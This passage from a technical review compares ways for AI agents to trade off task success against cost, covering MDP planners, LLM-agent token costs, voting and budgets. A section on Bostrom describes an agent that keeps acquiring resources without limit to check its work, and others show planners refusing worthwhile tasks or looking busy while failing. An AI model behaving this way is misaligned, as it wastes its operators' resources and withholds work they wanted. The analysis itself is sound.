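Roche and colleagues also argue that in some work the cost of a failed run has no meaning. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds do nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares only how many drones arrive and how fast. This argument is convincing where cost means delivery time, but not where it means tokens, computing time or outside services, which providers charge for whether or not the run succeeds. A deployer who pays for every run should therefore use total expected cost, and can still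 report the average time of successful runs separately.

The deployer should also count the resources the agent uses after it reaches a dead end. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested planners on a grid where crossing a door could make the goal disappear, after which every move had an added cost. Two routes had the same probability of success. The first had a lower cost while the goal remained, and the second had a smaller added cost once it was gone. Standard planners, which counted all moves, took the second route, while the S3P planner took the first. MCMP leaves out the added cost, which an agent would avoid by stopping when the goal disappeared but would incur if it carried on.

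### What failed runs cost in practice

Language-model agents often keep working when they are failing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 successive releases of a coding agent, reports an average of 258,700 tokens for resolved tasks and 697,700 for unresolved ones. It attributes the difference to failing agents getting caught in loops of editing, testing and reading. If an agent with these averages resolved 70% of its tasks, it would use about 390,000 tokens per task attempted. Dividing its total tokens, including those used on failures, by the number of resolved tasks gives about 558,000, more than twice the average for resolved tasks alone.

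The gap between failed and successful runs varies by agent and resource. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that when repairs involved changing several separate parts of a program, failed attempts cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. For one agent, Gemini-cli, failed repairs made up 87.7% of the total cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs lasted about four times as long as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much. Harder tasks probably explain part of these differences, because they take more work and fail more often, but the failed runs still have to be paid for.

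A shorter time limit would reduce the waste, but *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* warns that it could also stop runs that would have succeeded. MCMP avoids this trade-off by assuming the agent can tell when it has reached a dead end. If the agent can only guess, stopping early may lower the success probability, and the policy may no longer be among the most reliable.

Reports that cover only successful runs leave out the cost of failures. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) compared agents that reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to services, with agents that used an ordinary command line. They calculated costs over completed runs and reported the cost of failures separately. Each group failed 3 of its 19 runs, but failures accounted for 12.9%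 of spending in the Model Context Protocol group and 2.2% in the command-line group. Six failures are too few to support much of a conclusion about the two interfaces, as Alier Forment and colleagues acknowledge, but the costs of completed runs alone would not have shown this difference.

### Minimising total expected cost

Total expected cost is also convenient to compute, because it is a sum over actions. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s, counting all runs. These numbers are called occupation measures. If c(s, a) is the cost of an action, the total expected cost is Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a), and a linear program can minimise it under three conditions:

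1. For every state s other than a goal, Σₐ x(s, a) ≤ start(s) + Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s), where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others, and the second sum covers every state s′ and action a′.
2. Σ x(s, a) · P(s, a, goal) = p\*, where p\* is the highest possible success probability.
3. No x(s, a) is negative.

The first condition means that the agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there. If it acts less often, the difference is the probability that it gives up there. The left side of the second condition is the success probability, since a run enters the goal at most once. To find p\*, one first maximises this probability under the other two conditions. Fixing the probability at p\* then ensures that the agent gives up only at dead ends, because giving up anywhere else would lower the chance of success.

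In the solution for the diagnosing agent, the expected number of actions per run is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for fixing an easy bug and 1 for attempting a hard one. The last number is 1 because half of all runs meet a hard bug, and those runs make two attempts on average. The success probability is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8, and a run takes 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 steps on average. The other 20% of runs reach the dead end, where the agent takes no action.

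Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability of choosing that action there, which turns a solution into a policy. Since p\* is a maximum, there is always an optimal solution with one fixed action per state. Conditional cost does not fit this program directly, because x(s, a) mixes runs that later succeed with runs that later fail. The two-stage method separates them by reweighting the transitions.

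Trevizan and colleagues also solve the problem using occupation measures, but combine them with heuristic search, which can avoid listing every state. They report speed-ups of up to an order of magnitude over the best earlier methods.

### Putting a price on failure

Both S3P and MCMP prioritise success, however much it costs. The alternative is to assign a finite penalty D to each failure and minimise the sum of costs and penalties. Consider a factory that can give a job to a robot, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs $100, or to an employee, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $500. A success-first ordering always selects the employee. With a penalty, the choice depends on the size of D.

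If the factory pays for the work whether or not it succeeds, the expected costs are 100 + 0.10D for the robot and 500 + 0.05D for the employee. These are equal when D is $8,000, and the robot is the better choice only if D is lower.

If we count only the penalty for a failed job, the average cost of the work falls to 0.90 × 100 = $90 for the robot and 0.95 × 500 = $475 for the employee. The break-even penalty is then (475 − 90)/0.05 = $7,700. Leaving out the cost of failed work takes $10 off the robot's cost and $25 off the employee's, which makes the employee look like better value. At a penalty of $7,850, for example, a factory that pays for every job should use the robot, but it would choose the employee if it left out the cost of failed work.

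Kolobov and colleagues add a rule that the agent gives up and incurs the penalty D whenever the expected cost of continuing reaches D. Without this rule, a state with a small chance of success could have a higher cost than a dead end, since the agent might incur the cost of an attempt and then the penalty. The rule also makes the problem easy to solve, because giving up becomes one more action, with cost D, that always ends the run. On 21 benchmark problems, this approach was at least ten times as fast as their method for the infinite penalty.

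But a low penalty makes the planner abandon tasks it could complete. If the factory has no robot and sets D at $500, using the employee has an expected cost of 500 + 0.05 × 500 = $525, while giving up costs $500. The planner declines a job that would succeed 95% of the time. In the example with the two routes, a penalty of 10 would make it give up at the start, although the safe route is certain to succeed at a cost of 20. Giving up is sensible if D is what the task is worth to the deployer. If D is only a guess meant to discourage failure, the planner may refuse worthwhile work.

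A somewhat higher penalty can still fail to favour the more reliable policy. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time and another that costs 3 and always succeeds. With the penalty D at 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a program could return either policy. The reported cost would not show whether the success probability was 0.5 or 1.

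Kolobov and colleagues also state, in their Theorem 7, that all penalties above some threshold give the same optimal policies as iSSPUDE. The theorem is right about success probability but wrong about cost, because a planner with a finite penalty also counts the actions in failed runs. In the example of the outside service, requesting access first costs 4 + 2D/3 and building first costs 9.9 + 2D/3. Requesting first is cheaper for every D, yet iSSPUDE prefers building first. A large enough penalty therefore gives the MCMP policy, which is better for a deployer who pays for every run.

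How large the penalty D must be depends on the task. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it, though their guess of 500 gave the highest success probability on all their benchmarks. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) takes a related approach, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal, and derives a formula for a reward large enough to guarantee a chosen success probability. In one of the tests by Roche and colleagues, where a vehicle risked flat tyres, a penalty of 50 gave a success probability of about 0.94 even when they required only 0.15, and a penalty of 100 made success certain. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) extends the finite penalty to agents that learn by trial and error.

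## What strict priority for success spends and ignores

A success-first ordering uses cost to choose only between equally reliable policies, however a deployer counts failed runs. No two of the four plans are equally reliable, so the ordering selects Large, which succeeds with probability 0.971 and costs 40 units, over Medium, which succeeds with probability 0.97 and costs 3 units.

Out of 1,000 tasks, Large completes 971 and Medium 970, so Large uses 37,000 more units to complete one more task. The earlier steps up the table require far fewer.

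| Step | Extra success probability | Extra cost | Cost per extra completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to Small | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Small to Medium | 0.07 | 2 | 28.6 |
| Medium to Large | 0.001 | 37 | 37,000 |

The ordering favours all three steps, and it would still favour the last one if Large used a million units. Following it can also reduce the number of tasks completed. An operator with 40,000 units and a long queue of tasks can complete about 971 with Large or 12,900 with Medium. The ordering compares policies for a single task, so it ignores the tasks that the operator no longer has the units to attempt.

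### The river problem

*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a person who wants to cross a river and can either walk some distance upstream and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each stroke moves a swimmer one cell forward with probability 0.8. Otherwise the current carries the swimmer one cell downstream, towards a deadly waterfall. Walking further before swimming reduces the risk, but only the bridge removes it, so an agent that puts success first always chooses the bridge.

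Suppose that a cell is one metre long and that crossing takes five successful strokes. Someone who enters the water 20 metres above the waterfall drowns only if the current carries them downstream 20 times before their fifth successful stroke. The probability of that is about one in 20 billion, yet the ordering still requires the person to walk on to the bridge. This is only because walking is perfectly safe in the model, whereas a real walk of several kilometres is surely more dangerous than that swim.

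Freire and Delgado's Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any amount L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is a problem in which following the ordering adds more than L to the cost and less than δ to the probability of success. The proof uses a single decision between two actions. One always reaches the goal, at a cost of more than L + 1. The other reaches it with a probability between 1 − δ and 1, at a cost of 1. The ordering ranks the first action higher. Freire and Delgado conclude that the ordering may misrepresent what people want, and that a small increase in risk should be acceptable in return for a large reduction in cost.

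### Why exact ties are rare

An exact tie between two probabilities usually has a structural cause, such as when no hole is within reach on the slippery grid. Without such a cause, the two would have to be equal by coincidence.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes a traveller who is at home at 11 in the morning and has to reach the airport by 11 at night. The probability of arriving on time is 0.999 if the traveller leaves now and 0.998 if they leave in two hours. A traveller who gives strict priority to success leaves now. That is reasonable only if missing the flight is at least as bad as waiting 2,000 hours at the airport, because leaving now adds two hours of waiting to every trip and prevents one missed flight in a thousand trips.

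Even plans that are equally likely to succeed will rarely tie in test data. If two plans each succeed with probability 0.97 and are run 1,000 times, their success counts will match only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, chance determines which plan ranks first, and the ordering ignores any difference in cost, however large. Many methods therefore use a tolerance, which treats small differences in success as ties, but the losses it permits can add up.

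### When there is no most reliable policy

In a finite MDP, some policy always achieves the highest possible success probability, but an agent that can keep repeating and comparing its work may have no highest probability.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repeated voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. For each move, their system samples answers from a language model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that samples are independent, that each is right with probability p, which is above one half, and that all the wrong ones agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

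1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table gives the results for p = 0.9.

| Required lead, k | Probability that the right answer wins | Expected number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.9999999997 | 12.5 |

Beyond the first few rows, raising k by one takes about 1.25 more samples and divides the error rate by nine. The probability of a right answer approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a larger k is always more reliable and the success-first ordering has no best policy here. Raising k from 9 to 10 takes about 545 million samples for each additional right answer, and the ordering still ranks 10 higher.

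This can happen because the state has to include the vote count, which has no upper limit. Capping the number of samples makes the model finite again, so a best policy exists. But that policy keeps sampling up to the cap as long as another vote could change the result, so in effect the cap determines how much it samples.

Meyerson and colleagues set a reliability target of 0.95 for the whole puzzle, rather than maximising reliability, and calculated the smallest lead, k, that would meet it. This lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, a lead of 3 was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

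Systematic errors would limit how far voting can improve accuracy. If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on 95% of questions and a 0.4 chance on the rest, stopping when one answer leads by 2 votes gives an overall accuracy of 0.954. A lead of 3 gives 0.960 and a lead of 4 gives 0.958. The best lead is 3 because longer votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the harder questions. Meyerson and colleagues tried to remove such errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Even before they added this filter, they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move was wrong in both runs. Removing systematic errors also removes a reason to stop voting, because requiring a larger lead no longer lowers accuracy.

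### Checking without end

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent can spend without limit on a modest goal. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has the sole goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, correct any mistakes, and check again. Each test is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, lists this under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal.

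Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring the resources has no relevant cost to the agent. An agent that weighed cost against success would stop testing when another test cost more than it was worth. Under a success-first ordering, any test that raises the probability of success, however slightly, is worth its cost. The ordering therefore satisfies Bostrom's condition even when acquiring resources has a high cost.

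Several things can still end the checking, including a success test that the agent can observe. In the MDPs described so far, a run ends at a goal state, and the agent knows when it has reached one. Similarly, a coding agent asked to make a test suite pass has nothing left to check once the suite passes, whereas one asked to fix a bug can never be certain that it has succeeded.

A further check must also be able to change the result. If the agent could not correct a mistake, looking for one would not raise the probability of success, and the tie would be broken in favour of stopping, which uses fewer resources. Checks can also do harm, for example by overwriting a file, and stopping ranks higher once a check would add more risk of failure than it removes. A deadline also limits spending, because nothing the agent does afterwards can affect whether it finished on time, although it could still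 use every available resource until then.

These limits all depend on the task, not on how large the bill has become, so an operator who relies on strict priority has to make sure at least one of them applies.

### Replacing the ordering with one score

The obvious alternative is to decide what a completed task is worth, call this value V, and choose the policy with the highest score:

V · p(π) − C(π)

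This ranks policies exactly as a penalty of V per failed run would. In the four-plan table, the best plan changes as V passes each of the costs per extra task calculated above. Small beats Nothing when V is above about 1.1, Medium beats Small above about 28.6, and Large is best only above 37,000.

Medium is the best plan whether a completed task is worth 30 units or 30,000, so an operator needs only a rough idea of V. But an operator who sets V at 20 when the true value is 200 gets Small, so setting V too low can reduce reliability without anyone noticing.

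A score like this also never selects some Pareto-efficient plans. Suppose a fifth plan succeeds with probability 0.91 and costs 2. No other plan dominates it, but no value of V gives it the highest score. Tossing a coin between Small and Medium also costs 2 on average and succeeds more often, with probability 0.935. An operator who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing without the fifth plan, but one who needs every run to cost about 2 units might still want it.

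A large enough V reproduces the success-first ordering. Suppose there are finitely many policies, all with finite costs. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest cost, and let g be the smallest non-zero difference in success probability. If V is greater than R/g, a policy that succeeds more often gains at least V · g in score, which is more than R, and loses at most R in cost, so it always ranks higher. Policies with equal success probabilities rank by cost, as the ordering requires.

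For the four plans, R is 40 and g is 0.001, so any V above 40,000 is enough. The exact threshold is 37,000, because the two plans that differ by 0.001 differ in cost by only 37.

No single V works for every problem. For any V above 1, suppose one action always succeeds and costs 3, while another costs 1 and fails with probability 1/V. The reliable action gains 1 in score from its higher chance of success but loses 2 from its higher cost, so the unreliable action scores higher. Freire and Delgado prove that no fixed penalty for failure works for every problem either, and that the same is true of discounting, which gives less weight to later costs.

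The required weight V can also grow quickly with the length of a task. If two plans differ in outcome only when 20 fair coin tosses all come up heads, their success probabilities differ by at most about one in a million. Each additional toss halves the gap and doubles the V needed. An operator who wants strict priority on long tasks is better off optimising in two stages than choosing a very large weight.

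### What strict priority assumes about preferences

No fixed V reproduces the ordering everywhere, so strict priority differs in kind from a very strong preference for success. It violates the continuity axiom, under which some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the best option is a success that costs 1 unit, the middle one is a success that costs 40, and the worst is a failure, and let α be the gamble's probability of giving the best. If α is below 1, the gamble might fail, so the success-first ordering ranks it below the certain success at 40. If α equals 1, the gamble is a certain success at 1 and ranks above the success at 40. No value of α makes the gamble and the middle option equally good. Anyone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of failure to save the 39 units therefore does not have success-first preferences.

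Hausner's theorem drops the continuity axiom and allows a list of utilities, but does not specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues find that two numbers are enough if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it, and the continuity axiom holds for all other outcomes. An agent with these preferences ranks gambles first by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome and then, if those probabilities are equal, by the expected utility of the remaining outcomes.

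If the bad outcome is failing the task, this result supports minimising conditional cost. It treats all failures as equally bad, even if one cost 1,000 units and another cost 5. A deployer who pays for failed runs does not rank them equally. Hausner's more general theorem also covers that deployer, because it allows a separate second number for each failure.

Shakerinava and colleagues also show that in a lexicographic MDP, as in an ordinary one, a single policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state. When an MDP instead has a constraint, such as a limit on average cost, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state.

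Their theorem assumes that every objective discounts the future, but a plain success probability does not. Without discounting, an agent can choose an action with the best value in every state and still never finish the task, like the agent that rereads code for ever. The two-stage method rules out endless postponement, so that such choices are enough.

### A bounded utility for cost

Freire and Delgado propose GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), a model between a strict ordering and a weighted score. When comparing single runs, GUBS treats every successful run as better than every failed one, and prefers lower cost among successful runs. A run with cost C has utility u(C), plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. GUBS ranks policies by their average utility.

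Their Theorem 6 shows that the utilities respect the rule if the function u falls as cost rises and stays between a minimum and a maximum, and if K is larger than the difference R between them. Even the highest-cost success then scores at least the minimum plus K, which is above the maximum, while no failure can score more than the maximum.

Suppose that every run of a plan in the four-plan table has that plan's average cost and that u(C) = e^(−0.1C), so R is 1. GUBS then selects Small if K is between 1 and about 2.3, Medium up to about 720, and Large above that. Like the weighted score, GUBS gives a sensible answer for a wide range of settings.

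GUBS also limits how much reliability a saving can buy, whatever the problem. According to Theorem 7, if π succeeds more often than π′, GUBS can prefer π′ only when

p(π′)/p(π) > K/(K + R)

In the worst case for π, every run has the lowest utility from cost, and π scores that minimum plus K · p(π). In the best case for π′, every successful run has the highest utility from cost, and π′ scores the minimum plus (K + R) · p(π′). For π′ to score higher than π, its best case must exceed the worst case for π, which proves the inequality.

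In Freire and Delgado's example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at an average cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If R is 1 and K is above 89, GUBS selects the first policy, whatever the two costs are.

This calculation assumes that a failed run has the lowest possible utility, which is true in their model because a run that never reaches the goal incurs costs forever. An agent that can stop after failing incurs only a finite cost, which may be low. The best case for π′ is then the maximum utility plus K · p(π′), and GUBS can prefer π′ whenever p(π) − p(π′) is below R/K and the difference in cost is large enough. In the example, K then has to be at least 100, rather than 89, to guarantee that GUBS prefers the more reliable policy. This guarantee limits the absolute drop in success probability, so with K at 100, no saving can make GUBS prefer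 a policy that is more than one percentage point less likely to succeed.

Crispino and colleagues use the ratio in Theorem 7 to classify rules. A rule has "α-strong" priority for success if it never prefers a policy whose success probability is less than α times that of the alternative. Lexicographic rules have α = 1. With GUBS, the designer can set α to any value below 1 by choosing K. Most other rules that trade success against cost have only α = 0, which guarantees nothing. A weighted score with V = 1,000, for example, prefers declining a task to completing it with certainty at a cost of 1,001.

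The guarantee depends on choosing K well. At the smallest value of K in Theorem 6, which is about equal to R, a policy that succeeds only slightly more than half the time can beat one that always succeeds. A designer could correctly say that such a system ranks every success above every failure, even if it fails in almost half its runs.

Results were better in Freire and Delgado's experiments on a river 5 cells wide and 100 long, where the bridge route took 201 steps. With K equal to R, GUBS kept the probability of crossing above 0.96 at all three current strengths. In the strongest current, however, it had a lower success probability than finite penalties or discounting at the same cost. A flatter utility curve narrowed the gap.

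GUBS has another weakness because u is bounded. The curve flattens as cost rises, so each additional unit reduces utility by less. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 10, an agent at the start of a run would give up almost one percentage point of success probability to save one unit. After spending 50 units, it would give up less than a hundredth of a point for the same saving. The best action therefore depends on past spending, and a planner has to track accumulated cost as part of the state.

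Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) prove in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs* that, for exponential curves like the one above, the best policy reverts to strict priority for success once accumulated cost passes some level. From then on, it maximises success probability first and considers cost only to break ties, which is the ordering GUBS was meant to soften.

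Bounding the utility of cost does not necessarily prevent Bostrom's endless checking either. Suppose an agent has a 10% doubt about its work, and each check uses 1 unit of resources and removes 5% of the remaining doubt. Under a weighted score with V = 1,000, the agent stops after 32 checks, when the resources needed for another would outweigh its benefit. Under GUBS with the same exponential curve and K = 100, it never stops, because the benefit of a check falls by 5% each time while the utility lost by using the resources falls by almost 10%. An operator who wants the agent to stop needs either a score in which cost keeps its full weight or a separate limit on resource use.

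### The case for strict priority

A success-first ordering needs no exchange rate between success and cost, so it suits an operator who cannot say what a completed task is worth, or a group that would never agree on a figure. If the model is right, the selected policy is as reliable as any available, and no weight set years earlier for a different kind of task has lowered its success probability unnoticed.

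The usual mistake under strict priority for success is overspending, which is also easy to see. An operator who moves from Medium to Large sees on the first run that the cost has risen from 3 units to 40, whereas one who has set V too low sees only a smaller bill.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a path past a dangerous area. A penalty for danger, or a constraint that permits some danger, produces a shorter path through the area, while the lexicographic method produces a path around it. They concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon in practice.

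Strict priority seems reasonable when a completed task is worth more than R/g, the whole range of costs divided by the smallest gap in success. The ordering then selects the same policy as a weighted score that uses the task's true value V, without requiring an estimate of V. Everest climbers may value success that highly. An operator choosing between Medium and Large would have to value a completed task at more than 37,000 units, and should check this before adopting the ordering.

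### Lexical priority under risk

Moral philosophers have long debated strict priority, which they call lexical priority. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, traces the term to Rawls. Many people think, for example, that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a view implies when an action carries only a risk of death, and argues that all three natural answers fail.

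- **Zero tolerance** forbids any action with some chance of violating the higher value. Almost every action has such a chance, so the view becomes absurdly demanding.
- **Maximal tolerance** applies the priority only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority never matters.
- **A risk threshold** applies the priority only above some probability. Two actions can then each be permissible although doing both is not.

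The success-first ordering corresponds to zero tolerance, and the walk to the bridge is the kind of demand Huemer has in mind. A threshold would avoid that demand, but the verdict could then depend on whether changes are reviewed separately or together. If an operator permits any saving that adds less than 1% to the failure rate, two shortcuts that each add 0.6% would pass as separate changes but fail as one. Huemer's own example is criminal justice. If a court may convict when the risk of error is small enough, over many trials it will almost certainly punish some innocent people, which the moral rule was supposed to forbid absolutely.

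Defenders of lexical priority reply, among other things, that an infinite penalty is a poor mathematical model of the idea. Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may themselves kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory gives no reason to choose the safest. Comparing lists of numbers in order, starting with the first entry, solves this problem because that entry can be the probability of death, which is finite. Success-first orderings already compare options this way.

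Lists do not remove the excessive demands of zero tolerance, so Smith also adopts a proposal from *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) that a decision-maker may ignore sufficiently small risks. A cut-off based on probability could undermine the rest of the theory, so Smith would base it on how abnormal an outcome would be. An operator might then ignore the chance that a data centre burns down but not an equally small chance that an unreliable test passes by luck. Someone must still judge which failures are abnormal, and that judgement determines how much the agent spends.

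In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) answer the objection within ordinary expected utility theory. As Smith explains the approach, each additional headache can count for less than the one before. If one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, no number of headaches is as bad as a death with a utility of −2. A small enough risk of death can still be worth taking to prevent headaches.

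GUBS does the same with cost, and one of Smith's objections applies to it too. Smith objects that the approach makes one person's headache matter less than another's merely because others already have headaches. Similarly, GUBS makes an agent's hundredth unit of computing matter less than its first, although the provider charges the same for both.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach distinguishes several kinds of theory that others in the debate had conflated, and proves which of them can give satisfactory answers under risk.

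Huemer considers making zero tolerance workable in another way, by giving absolute priority only to features that most actions have no chance of having. Huemer doubts that real actions offer such certainty, but MDPs do, because whoever builds the model decides which outcomes have probability zero. In the river model, walking carries no risk. A model of a coding agent may likewise assume that reading a file can never cause a failure.

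These zeros create the ties that allow cost to matter, but choosing them also means ignoring small risks. If reading a file actually causes a failure once in 10,000 times, the agent will still treat it as perfectly safe and do it whenever that saves money. The true probability of success will then fall while the calculated one stays the same. An agent using a simplified model can therefore trade reliability for savings even though strict priority forbids it.

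## Cost first, fixed budgets and success floors

Putting cost first avoids overspending, but it usually stops the agent from doing anything. The cost-first ordering uses success probability only to break ties among the cheapest policies, so in the four-plan table it selects Nothing, which is free. The same happens with any task that is free to decline but not to complete. The ordering ranks Nothing above even a plan that always succeeds and costs a thousandth of a unit.

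An operator would soon notice an agent that declined everything. The loss is harder to see if the operator requires an attempt at every task. The ordering then selects the lowest-cost attempt, so it ranks Small, which succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1, below a plan that succeeds 1% of the time at a cost of 0.99. The agent looks busy and uses few resources, and the failures appear only when someone checks the results.

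Cost can safely come first only when success is already settled, as in the second stage of the two-stage method, which minimises cost among equally reliable policies.

Multiplying success by a discount for cost also avoids Nothing. Ding and colleagues give a completed task a reward of 1, multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each test or lookup, and give a failed task 0. Declining also scores 0, so any plan with some chance of success has a higher expected score. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that can answer a question correctly from memory with probability 0.80 should look it up if that raises the probability to 0.95, because 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, but not if it raises the probability only to 0.85, because 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The factor is still an exchange rate between success and cost, and an operator who sets it too low gets a less reliable agent.

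More often, operators who don't want to choose an exchange rate between success and cost set a limit on one of them. With a budget, the agent maximises success probability while keeping cost below a maximum. With a success floor, it minimises cost while keeping success probability above a minimum. Researchers call an MDP with either kind of limit a constrained MDP.

### Budgets on the average and on each run

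A budget can apply to the average cost over many runs or to the cost of every single run. The linear program for total expected cost can handle an average budget with small changes. It now maximises the success probability, and one new condition keeps the total expected cost at or below the budget.

If the operator may also choose between the four plans at random, the best choices are as follows.

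| Average budget | Best choice | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing for half of tasks, Small for half | 0.45 |
| 1 | Small | 0.90 |
| 2 | Small for half of tasks, Medium for half | 0.935 |
| 3 | Medium | 0.97 |
| 10 | Medium for 81% of tasks, Large for 19% | 0.9702 |
| 40 | Large | 0.971 |

An agent with a budget of 10 uses 7 more units per task than one with a budget of 3 and completes about two more tasks in 10,000. Below the limit, success still has strict priority, and saving a unit has no value. A budget therefore limits how much an agent with the success-first ordering can overspend, but does not otherwise reduce the overspending.

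A limit on the cost of each run is stricter than a limit of the same size on the average cost. Each attempt by the bug-fixing agent costs 1 unit. If the average cost may not exceed 2 units, the agent can retry without limit, because its runs cost only 1.43 units on average. It then succeeds with probability 0.857, and about one run in 400 takes more than five attempts. If no run may cost more than 2 units, the agent can retry only once, and its success probability falls to 0.78.

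An operator who pays one monthly bill can limit the average cost per run, but a customer who has agreed to pay at most 2 units for one repair needs a limit on the cost of that run.

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent under an average limit on vouchers. The agent handles simulated disputes about late, damaged or incomplete food deliveries. It can compensate customers with vouchers, but should do so in fewer than 30% of dialogues. The training method penalises each voucher, raising the penalty while the voucher rate is above 30% and lowering it while the rate is below.

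In the harder of two test settings, the larger of the two trained models gave vouchers in 27.5% of dialogues and averaged 3.05 out of 5 for satisfaction. GPT-4.1, without this training, gave them in 70% and averaged 1.91. The smaller trained model gave them in 30.8%, slightly over the limit, so training an agent towards a limit does not guarantee that it will stay within it.

Gao and colleagues also trained the smaller model without a penalty and with a fixed one. The voucher rate was 38.8% without the penalty and 24.6% with it, and the penalty lowered satisfaction from 2.74 to 2.52. The four-plan table shows why a fixed penalty can miss a target. Meeting an average budget of 2 requires using Small for half the tasks and Medium for the other half. At a penalty of 0.035 in success probability per unit of cost, the two plans tie. Small is better for every task if the penalty is slightly larger,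 and Medium is better for every task if it is slightly smaller, so no fixed penalty makes this even split the only best choice.

The satisfaction scores need some caution, partly because a language model simulated the customers and gave the scores. In addition, the model trained with no penalty scored 2.60, less than the model trained under the limit. Removing a limit cannot lower the best achievable result, so some of the difference must come from the training process.

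### A budget and a deadline for a single workflow

Limits on a single run require a different method, because the best action depends on how much money and time remain. *On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which some subtasks cannot start until others have finished. For each ready subtask, the system chooses a language model and the number of attempts to run in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. More attempts raise the chance of completing the current subtask but leave less money for later ones.

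The objective is the probability that the workflow finishes within both the budget and the deadline. Overrunning either limit counts as failure, so there is only one quantity to maximise. The state consists of the completed subtasks, the remaining money and the remaining time. In principle, one can calculate the best action for every state by working backwards from the end, and no random choices are necessary. In practice, there are too many states for this, because the number of possible sets of completed subtasks grows exponentially with the size of the workflow.

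Wang and colleagues approximate this calculation with a method they call Monte Carlo Portfolio Planning, or MCPP, which repeats four steps:

1. It lists candidate allocations of models and parallel attempts to the subtasks that are ready.
2. It simulates the rest of the workflow many times after each candidate. In these simulations, every later subtask uses the same model and the same number of attempts, which is 1, 4, 16 or 64. The method tries each such combination and scores the candidate by the best one.
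3. It carries out the candidate with the highest estimated probability of finishing within both limits.
4. It observes which subtasks succeeded, updates the remaining money and time, and plans again.

If its probabilities are exact rather than estimated by simulation, this method is at least as likely to finish as the best of the simple policies it simulates. Wang and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last round of decisions. When the number of simulations is limited, their guarantee covers each decision separately and allows for sampling error.

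Wang and colleagues compared MCPP with two simpler methods. Uniform divides the budget equally among the subtasks before the work begins. Retry reacts to failures as they happen, but always uses the same model and the same number of parallel attempts. For both, they reported results with the best available model and, for Retry, the best number of parallel attempts. The tests simulated 103 workflows for formal mathematical proofs and 462 for programming, using 512 recorded attempts for each pairing of a model with a subtask.

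MCPP had the highest completion rate at every budget. Its advantage was particularly large at the smallest budget, $0.05, and grew with the number of subtasks on the proof workflows. The table gives its completion rates on the proof workflows with 64 simulations per estimate.

| Budget per workflow | Deadline of 15 minutes | Deadline of 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| $1 | 82.8% | 86.6% |
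| $20 | 84.7% | 96.4% |

With a budget of $0.05, extra time barely helps because the money runs out first. Raising the budget from $1 to $20 adds 1.9 percentage points to task success with a 15-minute limit, and 9.8 with a 120-minute limit. An operator who relaxes one limit can therefore gain very little if the other causes the failures.

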